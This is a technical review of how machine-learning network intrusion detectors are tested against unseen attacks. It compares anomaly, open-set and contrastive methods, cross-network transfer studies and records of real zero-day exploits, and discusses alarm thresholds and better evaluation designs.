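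Rare benign traffic limits both methods. Traffic from a yearly backup or a misconfigured printer can be as unusual as an attack, and to be detected at a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack has to score higher than 99% of benign flows.

### High rankings but few detections

Zaro trained an isolation forest of 200 trees and an autoencoder on the same benign flows as his supervised detectors, and set their thresholds the same way. Neither was trained on any attacks, so every attack family was unseen.

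| Attack family | Isolation forest, detection | Isolation forest, AUROC | Autoencoder, detection | Autoencoder, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 0.3% | 0.884 | 4.7% | 0.855 |
| DDoS | 0.0% | 0.883 | 0.6% | 0.959 |
| Port scan | 61.0% | 0.973 | 17.9% | 0.974 |
| Password guessing | 0.0% | 0.867 | 0.0% | 0.886 |
| Botnet | 1.7% | 0.747 | 4.5% | 0.780 |
| Web attack | 0.0% | 0.915 | 0.0% | 0.951 |
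| **Average** | **10.5%** | **0.878** | **4.6%** | **0.901** |

Both detectors ranked most attacks above most benign flows, but rarely above the most unusual 1% of benign flows. The autoencoder's AUROC on DDoS was 0.959, yet it caught fewer than one in 100 DDoS flows. On average, both detectors did worse than all four supervised detectors on withheld families.

Port scans are the exception. The isolation forest caught 61.0% of them, compared with 48.1% for the random forest and less than 10% for the other three supervised models. The flow features therefore contained enough evidence to catch many of the port scans that XGBoost and the neural networks missed.

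An attack that an anomaly detector misses may still be detectable by other means. Neither baseline caught any password guessing, but the random forest caught 57.3% of it without having trained on that attack family. An operator could run a random forest and an isolation forest together, but if each kept its own 1% threshold, the pair could raise up to twice as many false alarms as either alone.

Zaro counted "Attempted" flows as benign, so the anomaly detectors may have learned to treat some of the attackers' failed connections as normal. That may also have affected these scores, but he did not test whether it did.

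Wilkie and colleagues found similar problems on LYCOS-IDS2017, the rebuilt version of the same recordings. On average across 11 attack classes, an isolation forest had to flag 58.6% of benign traffic to catch 95% of the attacks in a class, and an autoencoder had to flag 20.5%.

### Combining unsupervised detectors

An earlier and much larger comparison favoured unsupervised detectors. In *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?*, Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) ran 47 algorithms on 11 datasets. They removed one attack category at a time from the training data, which gave 58 variants, and tested on all the attacks. They also built ensembles, each combining 10, 20 or 50 copies of one unsupervised algorithm. Bagging trains the copies on different random samples and combines their votes, while boosting changes how often it samples each training example from one copy to the next.

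Their best ensemble boosted an algorithm called FastABOD, which measures the angles at a flow between pairs of its neighbours. These angles vary widely for a flow with neighbours on all sides, and less for an outlier, whose neighbours all lie in much the same direction.

| Algorithm | Detection of withheld attacks | Detection of all attacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 38% | 82% | 94.8% |
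| Random forest | 35% | 74% | 94.5% |
| Isolation forest | 55% | 63% | 87.6% |
| FastABOD alone | 64% | 65% | 85.3% |
| FastABOD, boosted | 65% | 76% | 90.8% |

Zoppi and colleagues conclude that unsupervised ensembles are the best choice for unknown attacks. Their results favour unsupervised algorithms, but combining copies of an algorithm added little to the detection of withheld attacks. Boosting mainly improved overall accuracy. It raised FastABOD's detection rate for withheld attacks by one percentage point, and the average over all their unsupervised algorithms from about 56% to 57%.

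The false-alarm limit may explain much of the disagreement with Zaro. Zoppi and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings to maximise the Matthews correlation coefficient, without fixing a false-positive rate. This coefficient combines true and false positives and negatives into a single score. In some of their datasets most records are attacks; in their CIC-IDS2017 sample, 79.7% are. Settings that score well on such a mix may raise too many false alarms on a real network. The unsupervised algorithms also trained on unlabelled traffic that included known attacks, whereas Zaro's baselines trained only on benign flows.

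They also found that boosted FastABOD tended to have a better overall score than XGBoost once withheld attacks exceeded about 10% of the test set. Few networks would reach that share. In the earlier example of a day's traffic, the unseen attack made up only 0.1% of flows.

### Letting a classifier answer "none of these"

Open-set recognition trains a classifier on known attacks but lets it reject a flow that fits no known class. Zaro tested one of the simplest versions, confidence rejection. He retrained the random forest and XGBoost to label each flow as benign or as one of the attack families left in training. Suppose a classifier gives a flow a 60% probability of being benign, 25% of being a port scan and 15% of being botnet traffic. An ordinary classifier would call the flow benign. With confidence rejection and a required confidence of 70%, the flow would raise an alert. Zaro set the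 required confidence so that 1% of benign flows would raise an alert.

| Withheld family | Random forest, ordinary | Random forest, rejection | XGBoost, ordinary | XGBoost, rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| DDoS | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 27.1% | 9.7% | 13.1% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 89.9% |
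| Web attack | 58.8% | 28.1% | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| **Average** | **76.2%** | **67.0%** | **40.2%** | **52.7%** |

With rejection, the random forest's average was lower and XGBoost's was higher. Botnet traffic accounts for 11.6 points of XGBoost's 12.5-point gain. The ordinary model's botnet results varied greatly between runs, so the gain is weak evidence of a general improvement. Most of the random forest's loss came from port scans and the 32 web attack flows.

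In every run, the rejection rule gave the same detection rate as flagging the flows with the lowest benign probability. When "benign" is the most likely class, its probability is the model's confidence, so the two rules are equivalent. When an attack class is the most likely, both rules raise an alert at this threshold. The changes in the table must therefore come from training the models to name attack families instead of giving every attack the same label. Zaro does not claim that this is the best open-set method, and more elaborate ones exist.

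### Pulling benign flows together

Wilkie and colleagues proposed CLAD, a contrastive learning method that trains on known attacks but scores a new flow only by its distance from benign traffic. In contrastive learning, a network learns by comparing examples.

The network turns each flow into a point $z$ on a sphere with many dimensions. The distance between two points is

$$d(z,z')=\frac{1-z\cdot z'}{2}$$

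This is 0 if the points coincide, 0.5 if they are at right angles as seen from the sphere's centre, and 1 if they are on opposite sides. Training processes a small batch of flows at a time. Let $B$ be the benign flows in the batch. For each benign flow $i$, let $P_i$ be the other benign flows and $N_i$ the known attacks. The loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\left[\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}d(z_i,z_p)^2+\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{n\in N_i}\bigl(1-d(z_i,z_n)\bigr)^2\right]$$

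The first term pulls benign flows together. Two benign flows at a distance of 0.1 add 0.01 before averaging, and two that coincide add nothing. The second term pushes known attacks away from benign flows. An attack at right angles to a benign flow adds 0.25, and one on the opposite side adds nothing.

After training, the method finds the centre of the benign training flows by adding up their points and scaling the result back to the surface of the sphere:

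$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i z_i}{\left\lVert\sum_i z_i\right\rVert}$$

A new flow's score is $s=-(z\cdot\mu)$, which runs from −1 at the benign centre to +1 on the opposite side. Any flow that scores above a threshold triggers an alert.

Wilkie and colleagues argue that this relaxes the closed-world assumption because the method models only benign traffic and uses attacks just for contrast. A flow can raise an alert without resembling any known attack. But the loss still includes no unseen attacks, so training doesn't directly determine where the model will place them.

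On validation data, the average distance from the benign centre, on the scale of $d$, was about 0.002 for benign flows, 0.022 for withheld attacks and 0.96 for known attacks. The paper describes the withheld attacks as lying at right angles to the centre, which would be a distance of 0.5, but these averages put them close to the benign cluster. The method separates them because it packs most benign flows even closer to the centre. The benign distances also have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so some benign flows must lie farther out than the average withheld attack, and rare harmless traffic is still a problem for this method.

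### A test on two very small classes

Wilkie and colleagues tested CLAD on Heartbleed and SQL injection, the same two withheld attacks they used to test their ordinary neural network. They tuned each neural model by trying 200 random settings on the training data alone, which kept the withheld attacks out of the tuning. They averaged the results over 20 runs. The Siamese network in the table uses an older contrastive method that treats benign traffic and attacks symmetrically.

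| Detector | Heartbleed, AUROC | SQL injection, AUROC | Benign flows flagged to catch 95% of Heartbleed | Benign flows flagged to catch 95% of SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.072 | 0.996 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Siamese network | 0.692 | 0.997 | 32.6% | 0.7% |
| Isolation forest | 0.955 | 0.722 | 11.0% | 65.8% |
| Autoencoder | 0.995 | 0.686 | 2.3% | 34.7% |
| CLAD | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

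CLAD is the only detector in the table that does well on both attacks, but on each attack alone a simpler method was nearly as good. On SQL injection, the ordinary network, which had trained on other web attacks, almost matched CLAD. On Heartbleed, the autoencoder reached 0.995 without training on any attacks, and another version of the autoencoder beat CLAD with 0.9998. The published AUROC improvement of 0.061 compares averages over the two attacks, which favours a method that does well on both.

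Both classes are tiny, with 11 Heartbleed flows and 21 SQL injection flows in the original CIC-IDS2017. The smallest class in LYCOS-IDS2017 also has 11 flows. Catching ten out of 11 gives only 91%, so a detector has to catch all 11 to reach 95%, and the result depends on the least suspicious Heartbleed flow.

Wilkie and colleagues also did not set an alarm threshold in advance. The last two columns use whatever threshold catches 95% of the withheld attack, which an operator could not know. They acknowledge that a real security team would have to choose a threshold using benign validation traffic. Their results are still encouraging because catching 95% of the two attacks meant flagging 0.7% and 0.3% of benign flows, so a threshold that flags 1% should catch at least 95% of each on average. An evaluator could test whether this extends beyond two small classes by withholding each of the larger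 families in turn, as Zaro did.

### The open-set version at a fixed threshold

Wilkie and colleagues extended the method to also classify known attacks by giving each class its own sphere, and called this version CLOSR. Its AUROC for separating the withheld classes from the known ones was 0.974, compared with 0.801 for a system that pairs an anomaly detector with a classifier.

CLOSR did much worse in a later test with a fixed threshold. In *Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models*, Ali, Niu and colleagues (2026) set its threshold to accept 95% of a reserved sample of known training flows. They tested it on two datasets of traffic from connected devices, CICIoT2023 and IoT-23, with nine attack categories withheld from each. Its F1 score for the label "unknown" was only 0.115 on CICIoT2023 and 0.390 on IoT-23.

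These results do not contradict the earlier AUROC, because they use different data and a different measure, and CLOSR had only 100 labelled training examples per class. When Ali and colleagues trained it on 10% of the available flows, it scored 0.238 and 0.373.

F1 for the label "unknown" also measures something different from Zaro's detection rate. A detector that labels an unseen flood as a known kind of flood still alerts the operator, but that label counts as an error in the F1 score.

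### A language model that compares flow records

Ali and colleagues built their own detector, SiamXBERT, on SecBERT, a language model already trained on cybersecurity text. They write each flow's features as a line of comma-separated numbers. For each known attack class, they train a copy of the model on groups of three lines. Two lines come from the same class, either that attack or benign traffic, and the third comes from the other. Training brings the matching pair closer together and pushes the third line away.

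To classify a new flow, each copy compares it with 90 training examples from each known class. If the average similarity is below a threshold, the answer is "unknown". To choose the threshold without using the withheld attacks, the researchers treat each known attack class in turn as unknown, find the value that works best each time, and average these values.

The table compares SiamXBERT's F1 for "unknown" with the scores of three other detectors. SAFE-NID examines packets with a smaller neural network. IDS-Agent uses a general language model, here GPT-6-luna, to weigh the outputs of several ordinary classifiers.

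| Detector | CICIoT2023, 100 examples per class | CICIoT2023, 10% of flows | IoT-23, 100 examples per class | IoT-23, 10% of flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamXBERT | 0.388 | 0.379 | 0.536 | 0.450 |
| CLOSR | 0.115 | 0.238 | 0.390 | 0.373 |
| SAFE-NID | 0.081 | 0.190 | 0.372 | 0.550 |
| IDS-Agent | 0.210 | 0.238 | 0.072 | 0.093 |

With 100 examples per class, SiamXBERT found about 80% of the unknown attacks in both datasets, but it also rejected 26.8% of the known traffic in CICIoT2023 as unknown. For a test with 50 flows from a withheld category and 450 known flows, that means about 41 correct "unknown" labels and 121 wrong ones. We can't convert this into a benign false-positive rate, because only 18 of the 450 known flows were benign.

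The withheld attacks did influence the choice of features and settings. Ali and colleagues tested 36 combinations on the withheld categories, then used the best one for each dataset in the comparison above. On IoT-23, the combinations scored between 0.247 and 0.536. With the best combination for CICIoT2023, SiamXBERT would have scored 0.299 on IoT-23, lower than both CLOSR and SAFE-NID. With the best combination for IoT-23, it would have scored at most 0.310 on CICIoT2023, still higher than the other detectors with the same amount of training data.

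They also tested whether the language model helps. SecBERT's prior training raised F1 by 0.113 on CICIoT2023 and 0.144 on IoT-23, compared with the same network starting from random values. A network that read the numbers directly, instead of as text, scored 0.125 lower than SecBERT on CICIoT2023 but 0.182 higher on IoT-23.

SiamXBERT's F1 rose to 0.816 when it was trained on IoT-23 and tested on unknown attacks from CICIoT2023, but was only 0.192 with the datasets swapped. Recall was about 86% in both cases, and most of the difference came from how much known traffic the detector wrongly flagged as unknown. All the known test flows came from the training dataset and all the unknown ones from the other dataset, so the detector could also have been detecting the change of network. Testing it on benign flows from the dataset it wasn't trained on would show whether it flags those as unknown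 too.

### What a language model may already have read

Even if an evaluator removes an attack from the training data, a language model may have learned about it during pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns from large collections of text. That text could include published dataset files or papers that describe how the attacks appear in them.

Memorised records probably matter little for SiamXBERT. Ali and colleagues extracted the features afresh from the recorded packets, so the rows of numbers should not match the published tables. The rows also contain no attack names that the model could link to text it was trained on.

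The risk is harder to judge for IDS-Agent, because both datasets were public before GPT-6-luna appeared and Ali and colleagues did not test whether the model's training data included them. If it did, the low scores suggest that this helped little. Replacing the older GPT-4o with GPT-6-luna changed F1 by at most 0.021 when the known and unknown attacks came from the same dataset. IDS-Agent depends on its classifiers, which can confidently label an unknown attack as benign before the language model processes it.

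In *From Flows to Words*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) used language models without further training. They described flows from UNSW-NB15 in short texts and added warnings for suspicious signs, such as a very high packet rate. The models had to label each flow "attack" or "benign" and give a probability. Without the warnings or detailed instructions, several models gave the same answer for almost every flow.

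With them, a model with 7 billion parameters caught 87 of 102 attacks in a sample of 200 flows, but flagged 28 of the 98 benign flows. At that false-positive rate of 29%, a network with a million benign flows a day would get about 290,000 false alerts daily. In a larger test, Rehman and colleagues chose a threshold that maximised F1 on a separate sample, and the model caught all 849 attacks but flagged 750 of the 851 benign flows. XGBoost reached 95% accuracy on the full test set. All the language models were small, so we can conclude little about what the largest current models could do.

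Rehman and colleagues did not withhold any attack class. Their attacks cannot all be counted as unseen, even though they did not train the language models on labelled flows. They chose the warning signs partly by studying the dataset, UNSW-NB15, and some prompts included labelled examples. The dataset had also been public for a decade, and they did not check whether the models had already trained on it.

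An evaluator could test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a published record and asking it to continue. An exact continuation would be strong evidence that the model had memorised the record, but a failure would not show that it had learned nothing from the dataset. It is safer to test the model on attacks recorded and published only after its training ended.

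## Whether withheld attack classes resemble real zero-day attacks

Researchers often describe detecting a withheld class as detecting a zero-day attack. Wilkie and colleagues, for example, call Heartbleed and SQL injection "zero-day" attack classes, although both had been public for years when the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded them. Zaro is more careful and calls a withheld family a "controlled proxy" for a zero-day attack. The proxy is valid only if attacks on undisclosed vulnerabilities are about as unfamiliar to a detector as a family missing from its training data, which records of real zero-day attacks give some reason to doubt.

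### What the records of real attacks contain

Jibunoh and colleagues combined three collections of zero-day records: 42 incidents they assembled themselves, 380 records from Project Zero (Google's vulnerability research team), and 892 from ZERO-DAY.cz (a database run by a security company). They report 937 unique records, though the overlaps they publish give 934, a minor difference.

They also report that about 71% of the vulnerabilities across all three collections involve memory corruption, in which an attacker makes a program misuse its memory, often to run the attacker's code. But that figure matches only the Project Zero records (268 of 380). Charrier and colleagues put the share at roughly 35% of the 90 zero-days that Google's threat intelligence group tracked in 2025. The two sources may disagree less than they seem to, because Project Zero lists 30 memory-corruption flaws for 2025,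 and 35% of 90 is about 32. Project Zero has only 40 records for that year, so it probably omits many flaws of other kinds, such as the command injection flaws that Charrier and colleagues found to be common in business software.

The figures for patching times are less reliable. Jibunoh and colleagues say that vendors patched 47.7% of one group of vulnerabilities within seven days, but the count they give, 63 out of 344, is only 18%. The percentage is more likely to be right, because they also report a median of nine days. Even so, short patching times don't support their conclusion that many claimed detections of zero-day attacks must have happened after disclosure. The time a vendor takes to fix a flaw is weak evidence of how long attackers had already been using it, and these collections don't record which detectors raised an alert.

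Jibunoh and colleagues' main argument, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that a zero-day attack exploits a new vulnerability but the attacker's behaviour usually follows a known pattern. Log4Shell attackers, for example, pursued the very old goal of running their own code on someone else's server, and only their route through a logging library was new. Jibunoh and colleagues conclude that a test on "novel behaviour" measures something other than zero-day detection.

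Every record involves an undisclosed vulnerability by definition, because the collections list only attacks that exploit one. The claim about behaviour could have been false, but it rests on the 42 incidents rather than all 937 records, and the researchers judged novelty from written descriptions, not network traffic. The records also include only attacks that somebody noticed. If defenders find attacks partly by recognising familiar behaviour, the records will underrepresent attacks with unfamiliar behaviour.

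### Does familiar behaviour make anomaly detection the wrong tool?

Jibunoh and colleagues also argue that anomaly detectors are poorly suited to zero-day attacks, because they look for new behaviour, which zero-day attacks don't show. They would rather researchers used machine learning to find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

This argument confuses resemblance to earlier attacks with resemblance to a network's normal traffic. An attacker's behaviour can be familiar from earlier attacks and still be very unusual on a particular network. Suppose a payroll server normally exchanges data only with staff computers, then one night sends 50 gigabytes to a rented server abroad. An analyst would recognise this as a common sign of data theft. An anomaly detector could flag it too, because it compares the transfer with the server's normal traffic, which requires no knowledge of past attacks. Familiar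 behaviour may even help defenders, since generic rules and supervised detectors may also detect it.

Jibunoh and colleagues also say that real zero-day attacks often look statistically normal. This premise would support the conclusion better, because anomaly detectors would miss such attacks, but the examples are weak. Two are Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let one program read another's data. Researchers discovered them, and there is no public evidence that attackers used them first, so they don't meet the paper's own definition of a zero-day attack. Another example is Heartbleed. In Wilkie and colleagues' tests, an autoencoder trained only on benign traffic ranked Heartbleed flows as more anomalous than almost all benign ones. Those few flows came from one staged attack, so they can't show what real Heartbleed attacks looked like, but they give little support to the claim that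 the attack looks normal.

A better reason to doubt anomaly detectors is their performance at a realistic alarm rate. Zaro's two detectors missed most attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, because a lot of harmless traffic was more unusual than the attacks.

Finding vulnerabilities early is valuable because it can prevent attacks, but an intrusion detector is meant to alert an operator to an attack under way. It monitors activity, so it cannot detect a flaw that nobody is exploiting. Jibunoh and colleagues point out that Log4Shell existed for more than eight years without any machine-learning detector reporting it, but a detector would have had no activity to report until someone exploited the flaw.

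### One intrusion, stage by stage

A real case from 2025 shows where familiar behaviour could help. Criminals broke into servers running Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to manage finances and other operations. According to Charrier and colleagues, the attackers were exploiting one or two undisclosed flaws by 9 August, weeks before a patch was available. In late September, they emailed executives at many organisations, claimed to have stolen data and demanded money. They said they belonged to CL0P, a known extortion brand.

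The last column of this table is an inference from how flow records work, since the victims' traffic is not public.

| Stage | What happened | What flow records would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 July | Suspicious activity, possibly early attempts | A few web connections from unfamiliar addresses |
| From 9 August | Attackers exploited the flaw | A web connection of unremarkable size and length, perhaps followed by an unexpected outgoing one |
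| Before late September | Attackers apparently copied data | Large or repeated transfers to an unfamiliar address |
| Late September | Attackers emailed executives | Ordinary email traffic, with no link to the server |

The part that makes this a zero-day attack is the exploit, and flow records reveal little about it because they omit the content of the request. The data transfer is a better opportunity. Suppose a detector has a 5% chance of flagging the early activity, a 5% chance of flagging the exploit and a 50% chance of flagging the transfer. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one alert is

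$$1-(0.95\times0.95\times0.5)\approx 55\%$$

The detector would score 5% on a test of the exploit alone. A withheld-class test can be too hard in a similar way, because it removes a whole type of behaviour from training and then scores the detector only on that behaviour. A real intruder with a new exploit may go on to do several things the detector has already learned to recognise.

How much this helps depends on what the detector has learned, because behaviour familiar to an analyst may be missing from the training data. None of the six families in Zaro's experiment consists of stealing data from a compromised server, so a detector trained on all six might have no useful example of the most visible stage of the Oracle attack. An alert at that stage may also come after the attacker has taken something important, although in this case it could still have come well before the extortion emails.

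Some zero-day attacks leave almost no evidence in network traffic. Of the 90 zero-days in 2025, 39 were in operating systems, including 15 in mobile operating systems. Attackers often use such flaws to gain more control over a machine they have already reached, and this step may produce no network traffic. A test on network flows can't represent a step that produces no traffic, whichever attack class the evaluator withholds.

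By contrast, most routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network can't run the software that monitors ordinary computers. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in such devices and think the true number is higher because of this limitation. When these devices are attacked, network traffic may be the main evidence available.

### Why the test may also be too easy

A withheld attack family usually comes from the same recording as the training data. In CIC-IDS2017, both come from the same simulated company, the same week and mostly the same attacking machine. A real attacker would use different machines and probably different tools, and would arrive after the company's normal traffic had changed.

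When researchers stage attacks, the way they do it can give a withheld attack traits in common with the known ones, which can raise its detection rate. Withholding a class from a staged recording doesn't remove these traces of the test network. Campos suspected that they explained his models' success on cross-site scripting, and he warns that a model relying on them would probably fail against the same attack run with other tools.

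The benign traffic is just as important. Zaro's false-positive rate rose above the planned 1% on traffic from later in the same week, and it can rise much further on a different network.

A withheld-class test can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a detector catches real zero-day attacks, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A noisy intruder who scans the network after breaking in may be easier to catch than the test suggests, while a quiet one who uses a stolen password on an unfamiliar network may be harder.

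### When the network changes too

Benign shift is a change in normal traffic between training and use. It is a separate problem from new attacks and can cause both false alarms and missed attacks.

For example, the packet-rate detector described earlier raises an alert above 600 packets per second. Suppose a company installs it on a network where a backup server sends 2,000 packets per second every night. The detector will raise a false alarm every night. If the operator raises the threshold to 2,100 to stop the alarms, the detector will miss a flood of 1,000 packets per second, which is the kind of attack it was trained on.

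Campos tested the effect of a new network by training on CIC-IDS2017 and testing on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then doing the reverse. The attacks in the two datasets come largely from the same tools. His third model, AdaBoost, combines many simple classifiers, each trained to correct the errors of earlier ones. The false-positive rates below follow from the recall and balanced accuracy he reports.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Recall | False-positive rate |
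|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 36.7% | 7% |
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 68.3% | 11% |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 63.3% | 32% |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 40.1% | 8% |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 29.5% | 21% |

Recall ranges from 23.5% for XGBoost to 68.3% for the random forest, but the forest also flagged about one in nine benign flows, compared with about one in 1,000 for XGBoost. A lower threshold might have brought XGBoost's recall closer to the forest's, so recall alone doesn't show which model transferred better.

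It is also unclear how much of the poor performance comes from the change of network. When Campos withheld whole campaigns within the 2018 data, the forest's best recall was 68.6%, almost the same as when he trained it on 2017. XGBoost's fell from 42.9% to 23.5%. The comparison is rough because the model settings may differ and both datasets have the labelling errors that other researchers later corrected.

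Two more studies from 2026 found much worse results on more distant networks. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of traffic from industrial devices, and tested them on two other networks of connected devices, Gotham 2025 and WUSTL-IIoT-2021. F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.18–0.28 on Gotham and 0.09–0.13 on WUSTL.

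Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, did the same with UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, another dataset from connected devices. A random forest reached 95.1% and 99.8% accuracy when they trained and tested it on the same dataset, but less than 40% when they trained it on one and tested it on the other.

These scores don't show whether the detectors missed attacks or raised false alarms. The published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to work this out:

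| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Attacks flagged | Benign traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Edge-IIoTset | Decision tree | 95% | 0.7% |
| Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | Decision tree | 57% | 56% |
| Edge-IIoTset | WUSTL | Decision tree | 98% | 99% |
| UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | Random forest | 38% | 62% |
| TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 53% | 84% |

On WUSTL, the decision tree caught 98% of attacks only because it flagged nearly all traffic. The random forest flagged a larger share of benign traffic than of attacks in both directions. The detectors could no longer tell attacks from normal traffic at all, so describing these results as a failure to detect new attacks would be misleading.

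Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, did no better than labeling every record an attack when Hossain and colleagues trained it on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on TON_IoT. Its 77.8% accuracy looks like an exception in their study only because about 78% of the test records were attacks. The model also flagged practically all the benign records.

Missing features, as well as different traffic, may have contributed to these failures. Both studies could use only features that their datasets had in common. Hossain and colleagues had seven for tests across datasets but used each dataset's full set for tests within it, so some of the drop may come from the missing features. Hakim and colleagues used the same 16 features throughout, but they filled four of them with zeros for WUSTL, which has no data for those four.

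Hakim and colleagues found one likely cause. They had replaced exact port numbers with broad groups to prevent the models from memorising ports, but the models relied on the groups instead. The decision tree's most influential feature was a missing destination port. The port was missing in 40.5% of the attack traffic in the training dataset, but in only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL. A test that withheld one attack class from Edge-IIoTset could easily have missed this problem, because other attacks recorded in the same way may also lack a destination port.

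To separate the effect of a new network from that of a new attack, an evaluator needs to test the detector on known and withheld attacks on both the original network and a second one. On the second network, the evaluator should score each attack with the original threshold and again with a threshold reset on local benign traffic. If the reset restores detection at an acceptable false-positive rate, the problem was mostly calibration, and an operator could fix it without attack examples.

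If it doesn't, the detector may need retraining on local data. Hakim and colleagues added 14,805 labelled examples from Gotham, which raised the decision tree's F1 there from 0.170 to 0.638. The same data didn't improve one of their neural networks.

Which of the four results matters most depends on who trains the detector. A company that trains on its own traffic mainly needs to know how the detector performs on new attacks and as that traffic gradually changes. A customer who buys a detector trained elsewhere also needs to know how it performs on a new network, since it will be running on one from the first day.

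### Closer tests and what they cost

The most practical improvement is to freeze a detector at a certain date and test it on attacks that became public later. The evaluator fixes the rules or model, the features and the threshold, so nobody can tune them to the later attacks. The clearest example for signatures is Holm's test of an old Snort rule set, which detected newer attacks 17% of the time.

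A trained detector is harder to test this way, because the evaluator needs labelled traffic from the same network before and after the date. Ideally, the later traffic would also contain new attacks. Campos's transfer from 2017 to 2018 does test on later data, but the network is different and most of the attacks are old.

Public exploit code could supply those attacks. Shoaib and colleagues have prepared their rule-writing system to handle Python exploit code for 651 vulnerabilities in a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Each vulnerability has a publication date, so an evaluator could train a detector on exploits for vulnerabilities published before a chosen date and test it on exploits for later ones. The main difficulty is the labour of installing the vulnerable software, running each exploit and recording the traffic. The attacks would still be staged,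 and most exploit code covers only the break-in, not the later stages that may be easier to detect.

Pauley and colleagues recorded two years of exploit traffic from real attackers and conclude that intrusion detection systems are underused as protection against critical vulnerabilities. Evaluators could test other detectors on the same recordings, but collecting them required about 300 cloud servers at any one time. The servers also had no ordinary users, so evaluators would have to find benign traffic elsewhere, and a detector might then learn to tell the two sources apart instead of recognising attacks.

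Servers like these also record only the incoming part of an attack. An attacker can't take over software that isn't there, so the recordings contain no data theft. And an attacker with a valuable exploit for a particular target has little reason to send it to random cloud addresses, so the traffic represents mass exploitation much better than espionage.

Another option is to store records from a working network and search them after a vulnerability becomes public. Bilge and Dumitraş did this with files in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), identifying malicious files that exploited known vulnerabilities and then searching historical records to estimate when and where those files first appeared. Of the 18 vulnerabilities they found, 11 had not previously been linked to zero-day attacks, and some of the attacks went unnoticed for up to two and a half years.

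The same idea would make a very good test of a network detector. The evaluator would run last year's frozen detector on last year's stored traffic and check whether it flagged an intrusion that was discovered only this year. Both the attack and the benign traffic would be real. But an organisation would have to keep detailed records for a year or more, which is expensive and raises privacy concerns. It would also learn something only if it had been attacked and later discovered the attack.

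In a live trial, an organisation runs the detector on its own network and analysts investigate the alerts. This is the best way to measure false alarms and the work they cause, but it is poor for measuring detection of zero-day attacks, because an attack that nobody notices isn't counted and there are too few attacks. If 50 organisations took part for a year, and each suffered a zero-day attack once every ten years on average, the trial would include about five attacks. Even if the detector caught all five, the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would start at 48%. No published live trial seems to report a detection rate for zero-day attacks.

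### Recent numbers and the effect of AI

Google's yearly counts, which stayed between 78 and 100 from 2023 to 2025, give a sense of how rare confirmed zero-days are. A newer analysis, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), suggests that the number is rising. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives these figures from it:

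| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days exploited per month, on average | 8 | 11 |
| All exploited vulnerabilities | 127 | 141 |

The number of vulnerabilities published each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers are known to have used only about one in 431 of those published in 2026.

Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks most of the growth in exploitation comes from vulnerabilities that are already public (n-days). Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the group as seeing rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Attackers may be using AI to study patches and work out how to exploit the flaws those patches fix. Some are also using AI for zero-days. In another 2026 report, the group described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI.

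Defenders are using AI to find flaws too. Jibunoh and colleagues cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google attributes to AI discovery let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The difference may be because researchers direct their AI systems at critical software.

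Even when defenders find a flaw first, attackers may exploit it within days. An AI agent called Hacktron discovered a serious vulnerability in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more followed within a week. They stole data, gave themselves more control and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners. NIST's definition of a zero-day attack excludes attacks that come after disclosure. But these attacks were still new to a detector last updated a week earlier, so tests on unseen attacks are relevant well beyond true zero-days.

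Using AI to find vulnerabilities could also make better tests possible. In 1998, Lincoln Laboratory had to invent four attacks so that its test would include some that no developer could have prepared for. A company that finds a flaw with AI could run an exploit for it on an isolated network, test detectors whose developers don't know about the flaw, and then report the flaw to the vendor. This would test detectors on an undisclosed vulnerability, although the evaluator would still carry out the attack rather than a real attacker.

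### Why withhold attack classes at all?

Defenders of the method can accept most of these criticisms. Zaro doesn't claim that withheld port scans are zero-day attacks. He keeps the network and feature extraction the same to measure the effect of leaving an attack family out of training. The cross-network studies show why this is useful. When a random forest flags 62% of benign traffic and 38% of attacks, the result has too many possible causes to show how the model handles new attacks.

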